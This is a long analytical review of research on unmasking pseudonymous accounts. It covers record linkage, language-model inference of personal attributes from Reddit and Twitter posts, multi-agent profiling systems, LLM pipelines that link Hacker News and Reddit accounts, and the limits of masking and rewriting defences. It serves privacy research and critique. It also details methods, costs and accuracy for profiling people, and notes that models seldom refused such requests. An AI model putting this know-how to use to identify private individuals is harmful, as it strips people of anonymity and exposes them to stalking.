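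The researchers then tested standard classifiers in two ways. For the first test, they used the same method as earlier studies. They took 850 people with known accounts on both sites and compared each of their Twitter profiles with each of their Facebook profiles, which gave 722,500 pairs. The best classifiers had a recall of more than 90% at 95% precision.

For the second test, Goga and colleagues searched Facebook for people with names similar to the one on each Twitter profile and found about 320 per profile. This produced about 270,000 pairs, fewer than in the first test, but they were the pairs most likely to cause mistakes. Recall at 95% precision dropped to 15%, and retraining the classifier on lookalikes raised it only to 19%. Another classifier, among the best in the first test, now had a precision of 4.5% at 23% recall. Even these results may be optimistic, because the search would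 have missed any lookalikes with very different names.

When the researchers loosened the threshold to accept weaker evidence, recall rose from 19% to 33%, but precision fell from 95% to 0.02%, according to the paper. The last figure can't be right, since even accepting all 270,000 pairs would have given a precision of at least 0.2%. They may have meant 0.02, or 2%. Either way, precision fell sharply because the classifier began accepting the many pairs of profiles that merely had the same name. At the strict threshold, it had mostly accepted pairs with friends in common.

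Recall rose to 29% at 95% precision when the researchers assumed that each person had at most one Facebook profile, because the software could then pick the best candidate and compare it with the runner-up, much as in the Netflix attack. When the researchers removed the right profile from the pool, the software returned a match for only 1% of people, and about half of those matches were duplicate or impostor profiles of the same person. Impersonation complicates this kind of matching. Among 1.4 million random Twitter profiles, 18,662 had at least one apparent double on Twitter.

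People did somewhat better than the software. Crowd workers who saw each Twitter profile next to the ten most similar Facebook profiles chose the right one 40% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time. (The paper gives their precision as 96%, but 40 right answers for every 4 wrong ones is 91%.) When the right profile was always among the ten, they found it 58% of the time. This suggests that public profiles often contain too little information for anyone to match them. It is weaker evidence about skilled investigators, who would have more time and could look well beyond the ten profiles.

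### Test accounts whose owners had linked them

To score these methods, researchers need to know which accounts belong to the same person. The easiest way is to find people who have publicly linked their own accounts, for example by listing them on a profile page. But these people are not trying to keep their accounts apart, and they tend to fill in more of their profiles.

Goga and colleagues measured how the choice of test accounts affects a classifier's apparent ability to link accounts across sites. They had one group of people whom they had matched by email address and another who had linked their own accounts on Google+. In the first group, 69% of the Twitter profiles had a photo, compared with 96% in the second. At 95% precision, the same classifier had a recall of 19% on the first group and 50% on the second, so the choice of test accounts alone made it look more than two and a half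 times as effective.

This bias affects much of the earlier evidence. Perito and colleagues took their linked usernames from people who had listed their accounts on Google, and acknowledged that such people may care less about privacy than most. The researchers could not test dating or medical sites, where privacy would matter more. The 2009 Twitter and Flickr study has a milder version of the problem, because its known pairs came from people with the same name or username on both sites. Narayanan and Shmatikov warned that the algorithm might do better on these people than on other users.

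Newer studies have the same problem. Lermen and colleagues tested their language-model pipeline on Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, with the links and other direct identifiers removed. They accept that this probably overstates recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary users. Even if it does, lower recall means lower precision. A classifier with 50% recall and 95% precision makes about 2.6 wrong matches for every 100 people. With the same number of wrong matches but only 19% recall, its precision drops to 88%.

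A pseudonymous account should be harder to match than any of these. Most people in the 2015 study used their real names on both sites, and the best software still found fewer than a third of them at 95% precision. Someone using a pseudonym has removed the name, and probably the photo and friend list too. But the 2015 classifiers compared only five profile fields and didn't use the text of posts. They most lacked information that strangers don't have in common. Without the friend lists, recall fell to 11%, even with the precision requirement loosened to 90%.

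## Turning free text into facts that can be matched

Until recently, a person usually had to read a forum account's posts before anyone could compare them with a record. Researchers in a field called author profiling tried to automate the reading by predicting writers' traits from their texts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond Memorization* that this work concentrated on a few traits, usually sex and age, because it needed texts by authors whose traits were already known. The best text-only entry in a 2018 competition learned from English tweets by 3,000 such authors and then predicted the sex of others correctly 82% of the time. That does very little to identify anyone, since a correct match on sex would have a match weight of about 0.7 points, and singling out one person among 100 million takes about 27.

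### What a model can read from a Reddit account

Staab and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf language models on 520 Reddit accounts containing 5,814 comments. Two of the researchers first read the comments and noted what they could about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The models saw only the comments and gave three guesses for each attribute.

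GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were fairly sure of, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2%. First-guess accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income, with location at 86% and occupation at 72%. In one example, a commenter complained about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

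These labels are the researchers' readings of the comments, not confirmed facts, so a mistake that both the reader and the model made would count as a success. The test also covered only the attributes the researchers had managed to label, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible combinations of account and attribute. GPT-4's score did not fall if it invented an occupation for someone who had given no hint of one. The 85.5% is therefore closer to recall, measured against a careful human reader, than to the precision of everything the model would put in a profile. But some of GPT-4's apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.

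The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. The paper reports that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Much of the difference in speed comes from running eight requests at once, but the difference in cost does not. Labelling one account would cost about $4.30 with a person and about 4 cents with the model.

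### From eight attributes to a whole profile

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that looks for any personal fact instead of working through a fixed list. It divides the work among four agents. A strategist decides what to do next, a retriever fetches the user's posts in batches of ten, an extractor infers facts from them, and a summariser merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. Each fact comes with the supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

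They ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and found an average of 86 facts per user. Explicit identifiers such as names made up only 0.2% of the facts. To check for invented facts, two of the researchers judged 1,000 facts chosen at random and counted a fact as correct only if both agreed.

All the facts with confidence scores of 4 or 5 passed, and these made up 98% of the total. The pass rate was 93% for facts with a score of 3. The paper also reports pass rates of 85% and 88% for scores of 1 and 2, but those can't be right, because by its own figures only about two of the 1,000 facts had scores that low.

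Nobody knew the truth about these users, so perfect accuracy at the top two confidence levels means that the two researchers found the inferences reasonable. Accuracy was lower in tests where the correct answers were known. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 invented people with known attributes, whom human readers have checked. On SynthPAI, 94% of AutoProfiler's inferences were correct at confidence 5, 86% at confidence 4 and 78% at confidence 3. These comments are harder to draw inferences from than most, because their creators removed explicit clues.

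Du and colleagues also profiled 220 Twitter users: the 100 most-followed individuals, 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students. They checked the facts GPT-4 produced about the researchers and students by hand against homepages and professional profiles, and found 88% correct for the researchers and 90% for the students. About 90% therefore seems a better estimate of accuracy than 100% for people who post under their real names, and accuracy might well be lower for people who are careful about what they reveal.

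Dividing up the work helped. On SynthPAI with GPT-4, AutoProfiler identified 95% of occupations, compared with 74% for the single-request method from *Beyond Memorization*, and 88% of locations, compared with 80%. The difference for sex was only one percentage point.

With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per Twitter user. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need about an hour, at a cost of $30, so they report that the system is more than 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. They based the hour on their own experience of profiling by hand, and did not compare the accuracy of the two methods. The Reddit users had written about seven times as many posts as the Twitter users, and longer ones, so each would have cost more to profile.

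AutoProfiler's designers chose not to link profiles to names automatically, partly for ethical reasons. Instead, they searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten Reddit users who seemed most identifiable. AutoProfiler's facts left one to five candidates per user, compared with 32 to 89 for facts from the single-request methods and 340 to 620 for facts from a commercial tool for detecting personal information. However, a wrong fact can narrow a search as much as a right one, and the researchers had no confirmed identities to check the candidates against.

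They also report that users who reveal sensitive information tend to reveal less that could identify them. This finding offers little reassurance because it follows largely from their scoring. They ranked ten categories of fact by sensitivity and by identifiability, and the two rankings are almost exact opposites.

### Five minutes on an invented social network

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) had an independent answer key. They recruited 262 people to spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network where all the other users were bots. Participants set up a profile, wrote posts, followed accounts and liked posts. GPT-4o then inferred the age, gender, region and personality of the 218 participants who agreed to this and had no technical problems.

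GPT-4o's guesses matched the recruitment company's records 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age. Participants rated its guesses about region as more accurate than its guesses about age, but some had entered their region in their profiles. Accuracy ratings had a very weak positive correlation with activity on the site (0.093).

The researchers describe these results as a marked improvement on their earlier test with single Reddit posts, where GPT-4o scored 76% on gender and 41% on age. But a two-point difference is too small to mean much with samples of this size. In the earlier test, an older kind of classifier, trained on posts from the same source, scored 66% on age. The two models were scored on different numbers of posts, but the gap is large. A language model isn't always more accurate than a trained classifier, and much of its uplift comes from needing no labelled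 examples.

Longer histories seem to help. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hundred tweets by each of 1,900 authors from the 2018 competition data, and it identified their sex correctly 90% of the time. The results on short histories matter because many pseudonymous accounts have posted very little.

### Stated facts, inferences and stereotypes

A profile may list a writer's height, home city and sex in the same format, even if the writer stated their height, implied their home city and gave no real evidence of their sex. Anyone matching the profile to a named person has to treat the three entries differently.

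In one of AutoProfiler's examples, a user discussing cars mentions being 6'5'' tall. The software only has to copy this down and can give the fact its ordinary match weight. Stated facts may still be false or out of date, since people joke, exaggerate and move house. Some participants in Yu and colleagues' study had deliberately entered false details.

Other facts have to be inferred. If someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six, the software can work out their year of birth. The hook turn is good evidence that the writer lives in Melbourne, though they might have moved there last month. If the software draws the right conclusion with probability a, then m, the chance that the right person's record agrees, drops to about a × m, while u, the chance that a stranger's record agrees, stays the same.

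In the earlier example of record linkage, agreement on the city added 9.81 points and disagreement subtracted 3.32. With GPT-4's 86% accuracy on location, agreement adds 9.60 and disagreement subtracts 2.14. Agreement is still almost as informative, but disagreement should count much less against a candidate because the software may have misread the text. Errors also reduce recall when the search requires several facts to agree. In the same example, the right person agrees on both city and occupation 72% of the time if the software makes no errors. With GPT-4's accuracy on these two attributes, that falls to about 44%, if its errors are independent.

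Models also guess facts from stereotypes. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a person writing about shades of lipstick. After software had removed every mention of the writer's sex, the model still correctly guessed that she was a woman. Such a guess may be correct more often than not, but it adds no information beyond the topic it came from. If the score already includes an interest in lipstick, most of the remaining candidates will be women, and agreement on sex will hardly separate them.

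Stereotypes are also most likely to fail for unusual people, who are the easiest to single out. A woman in an overwhelmingly male trade has a rare combination of facts, but if a model assumes she is a man, her real sex will count as evidence against the correct match and in favour of her male colleagues.

High average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to identification. About 40% of the labels in *Beyond Memorization* concerned sex or relationship status, two of the attributes that GPT-4 inferred best. Even knowing someone's sex with certainty is worth only one point, compared with nearly ten for their city. A system that got better at inferring occupation and location but worse at inferring sex could be much more dangerous despite a lower average score.

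### When one clue becomes several facts

Adding match weights is valid only if the fields are independent, and extraction by a language model makes this less likely because the model can infer some fields from others. Suppose a comment shows that its author is a surgeon, and the model adds a high income and a university degree. If 20% of candidates have that income, 35% have a degree, and m is 0.9 for both, treating the two fields as independent evidence multiplies the odds of a match by about 12. But nearly all surgeons have both, so these fields add almost no evidence once the occupation has been counted.

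Models are good at inferring missing attributes from known ones. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census attributes for each of 1,000 New York residents born abroad and asked it to predict another. It predicted place of birth, income and sex almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. An income in a profile may therefore be inferred from the occupation and neighbourhood already listed, and add no new evidence.

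Errors can spread in the same way. If a model mistakes a husband's hospital job for the writer's own, the profile may gain a wrong occupation, employer and income. All three errors then lower the right person's match score and raise that of a stranger who works at the hospital. When Du and colleagues replaced 10% of each synthetic user's comments with other people's, AutoProfiler's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points on any attribute. But random comments from strangers tend to contradict each other, so this test doesn't show how well the system would handle a consistent misreading.

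One remedy is to score the facts together. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes the attributes that a model has inferred correctly and uses census data to estimate how likely the whole combination is to lead to the right person in the US population. It uses the statistical model by Rocher and colleagues, which accounts for attributes that vary together. This prevents double counting for attributes that a census covers, but censuses don't record hobbies or favourite pubs. The method also doesn't tell an attacker which of the inferred facts are correct.

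### Masking and rewriting

The same abilities suggest a defence, which is to remove the revealing parts of a text before anyone else sees it. The usual tools look for names, places, dates and similar items and blank them out. Staab and colleagues ran one such tool, from Microsoft's Azure service, on the Reddit comments in their study. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% but was still about 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected.

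Accuracy fell by 41 points, from 85% to 44%, for facts that the writer had more or less stated, but by only 14 points for facts that took real reasoning to infer. The paper also reports a drop of 8 points for the hardest facts, but there were only 13 of these, so the drop amounts to one fact.

A language model can also rewrite the text. In the method from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, one model tries to infer the author's attributes, a second rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two steps repeat for several rounds. An attacking model's accuracy on 426 of the Reddit accounts was 86.7% with the original text, 66.3% after Azure masked it and 41.6% after GPT-4 rewrote it over five rounds.

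The 41.6% overstates how much useful information is left. After three rounds, the attacker could still name the right country 46% of the time. It could name the right city only 1% of the time, compared with 25% after masking. If half the candidates live in the country, knowing it adds one point. Participants in a 50-person study also found the rewritten comments much easier to read than the masked ones, although each round moved the meaning further from the original.

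This method's success depends heavily on the list of attributes it is given to hide. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write texts about 100 synthetic people with realistic combinations of census attributes. Each text conveyed five ordinary facts, chosen so that together they would almost always identify the person. Texts that stated their facts openly also included a direct identifier, such as a phone number. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if an attacking model recovered the direct identifier, or enough facts to give at least about a one in five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

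| Treatment of the text | Facts stated plainly | Facts stated in unusual forms | Facts only implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of 12 existing tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Repeated rewriting, given the full list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

Rewriting nearly eliminated the risk from plainly stated facts when it had the full list, but did no better on them than the average tool when it had only a third of the list. People who write about their lives online don't know which details will give them away, so the last row is probably closer to ordinary use.

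The tools barely reduced the risk from implied facts, but that risk was much lower to begin with. The attacking model reached the one-in-five mark for only 32% of people, although all five facts together would have identified nearly everyone. Even a capable model evidently loses a lot of the information in hints when it turns them into fields.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested whether someone who already knows a few facts about a person could find that person's record after it had been masked or rewritten. The records were patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They gave a search program three reworded facts from one record and had it look for that record. It found the right one 92% of the time in the original text, 79% after masking by Azure and 54% after repeated rewriting.

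Again, rewriting protected the details on its list. The program found the right record 39% of the time when the three facts came from the start of a description, which usually gives the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The rate was 64% when they came from the end, which has more miscellaneous details such as lab results.

The paper's best-known figure is that 74% of the information was still available after Azure masked the text. The unmasked text scored 85% by the same measure, so the tool removed very little of what an attacker could obtain. Xin and colleagues got much stronger protection from synthetic records generated with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. But a model answering the exam questions did slightly worse with these records than with no patient description.

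AI companies could also train their models to refuse such requests. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 and GPT-5 never flagged the requests as unsafe, and Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4% of them. Krčo and colleagues, using a different request, found that GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. Refusals may deter casual users, but AutoProfiler also worked well with Llama 3, which anyone can run on their own hardware.

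### What older research expected

Earlier researchers, from Fellegi and Sunter to Goga and colleagues, mostly treated reading as work for people, took the cost of human readers as given, and studied the steps they could automate. They don't seem to have thought that software could never read well enough. Author profiling came closest to automating the reading, but training a classifier for each attribute would never have produced 86 facts about a stranger.

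Earlier research was better at predicting how the defence would fare. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argued in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that removing private details from text could reduce the risk but never guarantee privacy, because whether a detail is private depends on its context and no specification can list everything to remove. The later tests of masking and rewriting support this. The paper did not estimate how much private information would remain, or how little it would cost to find it with a model.

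The uplift at this step is mainly lower cost. On the Reddit comments, GPT-4 did almost as well as two careful readers at about a hundredth of the price. Earlier research gave little reason to expect this.

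## Finding and checking a match among thousands of candidates

After extracting facts from an account's posts, software still has to find the one person who fits them among thousands of candidates. Goga and colleagues expected software to produce a shortlist and a human to sift through it. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues published a pipeline in which language models do both jobs, and tested it in three closed-world experiments.

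### Four stages and their predecessors

The pipeline has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. Record linkage already had a procedure for each. In *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, Binette and Steorts (2020) give the usual sequence as aligning the files' attributes, blocking, linking, and merging the linked records into one.

Extraction corresponds to aligning the attributes. In an example from Binette and Steorts, software splits a sentence saying where someone lives into house number, street, town and state, which works because addresses have a predictable form. The language models do the same for years of unstructured forum comments. Depending on the experiment, they reduce a person's posts to a short biography, a set of film reviews or a list of lasting traits.

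Search serves as the blocking step. The software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the candidates nearest to the target. An embedding reflects the whole summary, so a single error is less likely to lose the match than it is with a surname code. Record linkage was already moving towards comparing whole records, and Binette and Steorts describe hashing methods that group records using all their fields at once. Those methods need records with comparable fields, whereas embeddings can place "writes firmware for pacemakers" near "embedded engineer, medical devices".

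A shortlist can still leave out the right person. In the experiment with split Reddit histories, the right account ranked first for about 60% of targets and in the top 15 for about 80%. The model that chose among the candidates was given only those 15, so it could not identify the right account for about a fifth of the targets. Newcombe's surname codes lost only 1.6% of the true links, but the data were far tidier.

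The reasoning stage replaces the match score. In the LinkedIn experiment, a cheap model reads a shortlist of 100 candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model then compares that candidate closely with the target. Neither model adds up weights. A model that reads two summaries side by side can in principle detect that two matching facts are really the same fact, which the additive scores of record linkage can't do, but nobody can inspect the model's m and u probabilities. Statistical offices divided the work similarly, keeping their expensive reviewers for a small number of pairs.

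Calibration means deciding which of the proposed matches to accept. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds and sent the pairs in between to a human reviewer, while Lermen and colleagues use one threshold and no human. They rank the proposed matches, either by the model's stated confidence or through a tournament in which a model repeatedly compares two of them and picks the more plausible one. They then accept matches from the top of the ranking down until precision drops to the level they want, such as 90%.

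Finding that point requires knowing the correct matches, as the researchers did. A real attacker would have to set the threshold using other accounts with known owners, and it might not work as well on the target accounts. Every figure below for recall at a given precision therefore assumes a well-placed threshold.

### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

In the first experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for the ones belonging to the same people. These people had linked their two accounts themselves. A stalker would search in the same direction, from a known person to an account. The researchers removed direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts but left in details such as universities, cities and technical skills.

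| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix Prize algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search plus reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search plus reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 90% precision, the older algorithm found one person out of 987 and embedding search found about 260. The full pipeline correctly matched about 540, wrongly matched about 60, and returned no match for the remaining 390 or so. Raising the stronger model's "effort", meaning how much it reasons before it answers, made no real difference at 90% precision but helped a lot at 99%, where one confident mistake has a large effect on the result.

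The paper's analysis of pool size gives a second figure for recall at 99% precision in the full pool, 33.0%. The two figures probably come from separate runs, since the embedding search results also differ slightly between the two analyses (4.4% and 4.2%). Low reasoning effort doesn't explain the difference, because that setting gave 36.0%.

Separate runs can differ this much because so few errors decide the result. A recall of 45.1% means 445 correct matches, which at 99% precision allows at most four wrong ones. A recall of 33.0% means 326 correct matches and allows at most three. A single extra mistake near the top of the ranking could account for the whole gap. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the higher figure, 42.1% to 48.2%, is calculated as if recall were a simple proportion, so it does not account for this sensitivity. I read the experiment as showing recall between a third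 and a half at 99% precision. Recall at 90% precision is much steadier, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

### Two tests on Reddit

Few people link their accounts publicly, so the other two experiments split individual Reddit accounts in two and tested whether the halves could be matched. The first used 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. A language model reduced their comments to film reviews, each with a title, an estimated rating and a date. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. With low reasoning effort, recall fell to 5.2% and 1.4%.

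In the other test, the researchers split users' histories into an earlier and a later part, discarded the year in between, and kept only users with at least 100 comments in each part. They then searched a pool of 10,000 for the later parts of 5,000 users' histories.

| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix-style algorithm, using only the list of forums | 0.4% | 0.2% |
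| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Extract, search and reason | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| All four, with the tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament changed the order in which the software accepted the proposed matches, but not the matches themselves. Even so, at 90% precision it added about twice as much recall as the reasoning stage had (19.5 points against 9.5). Many of the correct matches had already been proposed, but the software had lacked a good way to tell them from the wrong ones.

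Tournament ranking needs thousands of proposed matches to compare with each other, so it suits someone unmasking accounts in bulk but is no use against a single target. It also did worse than the model's stated confidence on the film data, where recall at 90% precision was 3.6% with the tournament and 8.7% with stated confidence. One likely reason is that a small model ran the tournament, re-evaluating the judgments of a much stronger one.

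The two Reddit pools were about the same size, so the gap between 8.5% and 67.3% must come mostly from the evidence. The test with the 8.5% result used only opinions about films, while the other used everything people had mentioned in at least 100 comments. Both tests were easier in one respect than finding a real second account, because these users weren't trying to stay anonymous, as a reader pointed out under the summary that Lermen and colleagues posted online.

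### How recall falls as the pool grows

To see how much the size of the pool matters, the researchers repeated the LinkedIn experiment with smaller pools of Hacker News accounts. These are the results at 90% precision:

| Accounts in the pool | Search plus reasoning | Embedding search alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
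| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

The paper's abstract advertises "up to 68% recall at 90% precision", which seems to be the result for 1,000 accounts.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the results with reasoning. For a pool of N accounts, it gives

recall (in %) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N).

For the full pool of 89,000, log₁₀(N) is 4.95 and the formula gives 54.4%, close to the measured 55.2%. For 100 million accounts, it gives 98.35 − 8.88 × 8, or 27.3%, but this is an extrapolation to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any tested.

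Record linkage would lead us to expect a gradual decline. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers everyone's match score by 3.3 points, so the people who can no longer be identified are those whose evidence was only just sufficient. The slope of the line suggests that each tenfold increase loses about 9% of people. Those who have revealed far more than the minimum remain identifiable in very large pools.

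It is uncertain how well the line holds beyond 89,000 candidates. Fitting it only to the four largest pools gives about 35% at 100 million instead of 27%, so the estimate depends a good deal on which points are included. The true figure could be lower because of the shortlist's length. If one stranger in the pool of 89,000 outranks the right account in the embedding search, a pool of 100 million similar people would contain about 1,100 such strangers, and the right account would not reach a shortlist of 100. An attacker could use a longer shortlist, but would have to pay for a model to read it.

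The makeup of the pool could push the figure the other way. The experiment measured the effect of adding more Hacker News users, many of whom work in the same industry. On a platform with 100 million accounts, most of the extra people would have little in common with a given software engineer, so the search could easily rule them out.

Lermen and colleagues similarly projected about 35% recall at 90% precision among a million candidates for the split Reddit histories. They describe the projection as coarse, and it relies on just three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000. Measured recall fell by only 13 points with reasoning and 21 without as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts.

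### The older method's handicaps

Lermen and colleagues conclude that their methods "substantially outperform classical baselines". The baseline in each experiment was a version of the Netflix Prize algorithm, and it scored near zero, which makes the uplift look enormous. Some of that gap comes from how they adapted the algorithm and the data they gave it.

The 2008 algorithm can't read text, so in the LinkedIn and film experiments it worked from facts that a language model had extracted from the posts. The gap in those two experiments therefore measures the gain from better searching and reasoning, but not from reading. In the split-history experiment, the algorithm got only a list of the forums each person had used, so that gap also includes the gain from reading the comments.

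The LinkedIn version of the algorithm worked from 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as particular programming languages, cities, employers and schools. It ignored anything outside that list, while the language models worked from free-text biographies. Even so, the algorithm ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, or about 50 of the 987, which is thousands of times better than chance in a pool of 89,000. Its recall fell to one person because it could not reliably tell which of its top-ranked accounts were right.

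The scoring formula may have contributed. It divides the weight of the attributes two profiles share by the weight of all the attributes that appear in either. Suppose a LinkedIn profile lists ten equally rare attributes. The owner's Hacker News account mentions four of them and ten others, so it scores 4/20, or 0.2. A stranger's account that mentions two of them and nothing else scores 2/10, which is also 0.2. Four agreements should count for far more than two, but this formula, unlike the original algorithm, penalises people for having written a lot.

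A different problem with the film version is that its scoring can be stricter than the original, although Lermen and colleagues present it as more forgiving. They describe the original as giving all-or-nothing credit for ratings and dates, but the version that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix data also reduced the credit gradually. That version added the credit for the rating to the credit for the date, whereas the new one multiplies them. If someone gives a film the same rating in both forums but discusses it six months apart, the match keeps only about 10% of its weight, compared with half under the original formula. Such gaps can arise on Reddit because people may talk about a favourite film all year, while on Netflix they rate it once.

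The language model may also have had better evidence. According to the paper, both methods used the same titles, ratings and dates. However, its illustration of the reasoning stage shows a model matching two people because both praised the same actor in the same scene. If the real reviews included such remarks, the model was comparing opinions that the older algorithm could not use.

### Too few films

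A shortage of evidence limited both methods in the film experiment more than anything else. On average, people discussed 2.5 of the same films in both places, and 48% discussed only one film in both. The best-known results from 2008 are for an attacker who knows eight of the target's ratings.

One or two shared films are seldom enough to establish a match, as a rough calculation shows. To be 90% sure of a match among 9,781 candidates, an attacker needs about 16.4 points of match weight. If one user in 50 discusses a given film, sharing that film adds at most 5.6 points. The attacker would therefore need at least three such films, and more if the films were popular.

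The results fit this well:

| Films discussed in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Goga and colleagues had found the same pattern with shared locations. A language model can make better use of the overlap between two accounts, but it can't do much when they share very little. Even ten shared films gave lower recall than eight ratings had on Netflix, probably because the model had to guess the ratings from the tone of the comments.

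### Better opponents

Ko and colleagues' rerun of the Netflix attack is a fairer comparison because it gave the older algorithm the kind of data it was designed for. The methods were still close in accuracy when the clues were cut from eight ratings to four. GPT-5 then picked the right record 94.8% of the time, Claude 4.5 97.3% and the older algorithm 90.5% to 91.8%.

With only two ratings, GPT-5 beat the algorithm and Claude 4.5 did not. Ko and colleagues examined the failures and found that Claude 4.5 often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 made more use of weak tie-breakers, such as how close the dates were. The reasoning stage can therefore help even on tidy data, but the gain is modest and much smaller than the jump from 0.1% to 55% in the LinkedIn experiment. Most of that jump must come from handling messy evidence that the 2008 algorithm was not designed for.

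Other baselines would have tested uplift better. One is the Fellegi-Sunter scoring method, which *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023) describes as one of the most popular in its field. Unlike the adapted algorithm, it would not have penalised a pair of profiles for attributes missing from one of them.

Neural networks trained to link accounts would have been stronger still. Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, tested one such network on 111,396 Reddit authors, using samples of 16 posts with their times and forums. The network ranked the right account in the top eight in 76.5% of searches. In a pool about a tenth of the size, the embedding search by Lermen and colleagues ranked the right account in the top 15 in about 80% of searches. Their test was harder in other ways, including a one-year gap between the halves, so these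 figures don't show which method is better. They suggest that a good shortlist was possible on Reddit five years earlier, without a large language model.

If so, the uplift comes mainly from the steps after the shortlist. The LinkedIn experiment gives some idea of its size, because embedding search alone is a much stronger baseline than the adapted Netflix algorithm. Adding reasoning to embedding search about doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it roughly eight- to tenfold at 99%.

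### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The training data of most large language models probably includes Hacker News and Reddit. A model might therefore identify a user from its training data, in which case these experiments would overstate what it can infer from the evidence. This is a particular concern for the LinkedIn experiment, because its subjects had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. The experiment removed those links from the test data, but they may still have been in the model's training data.

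Lermen and colleagues make three points in reply. The first is that results improved with more reasoning effort, which memory alone wouldn't explain. This is partly fair, but a model that reasons for longer may also remember more, and in the LinkedIn experiment the improvement appeared only at very high precision. The second is that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in most training data. That would make it harder for a model to have memorised both sides of a pair, but it doesn't address the links on the Hacker News pages.

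Their third point is that memory would help a real attacker too, so the threat is just as serious for any platform that model developers have used for training. That is true for established accounts on those platforms, but it gives less reason to expect the same results for an account opened last month or a forum that no developer has copied.

Later evidence shows that models can bring outside knowledge to the task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that models can name a Reddit user from a set of their comments alone, which means they must have learned something about that user beforehand. But in the same paper, models also did well on private texts whose authorship had never been public, so they don't need to have memorised the text itself.

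The film experiment offers the best evidence that models don't make most of their matches from memory. A model is unlikely to recognise somebody from a few film reviews, and recall rose steeply with the number of films the two halves had in common, as expected if the model was comparing them. The experiments with the highest recall used much richer summaries, and it is still unclear whether memory explains most of their matches. Rerunning them on accounts created after the models' training data ends would largely settle this.

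## Identifying authors by style when writing samples are available

Stylometry identifies authors by measuring their habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing, so it can work even on someone who never mentions a job or a home town. It has traditionally needed some writing by each candidate for comparison, such as a blog under their real name, although language models can sometimes name an author without any samples.

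### Counting small words

The best-known early case is the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pseudonym "Publius". Hamilton and Madison were both later credited with the same twelve essays. The subject matter didn't help much in telling them apart, because both men were defending the same constitution. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace instead compared how often each man used function words, such as "of", "and" and "upon", which depend little on the topic. Writers also don't consciously control how often they use these words, as Luyckx and Daelemans (2008) note in *Authorship Attribution and Verification with Many Authors and Limited Data*.

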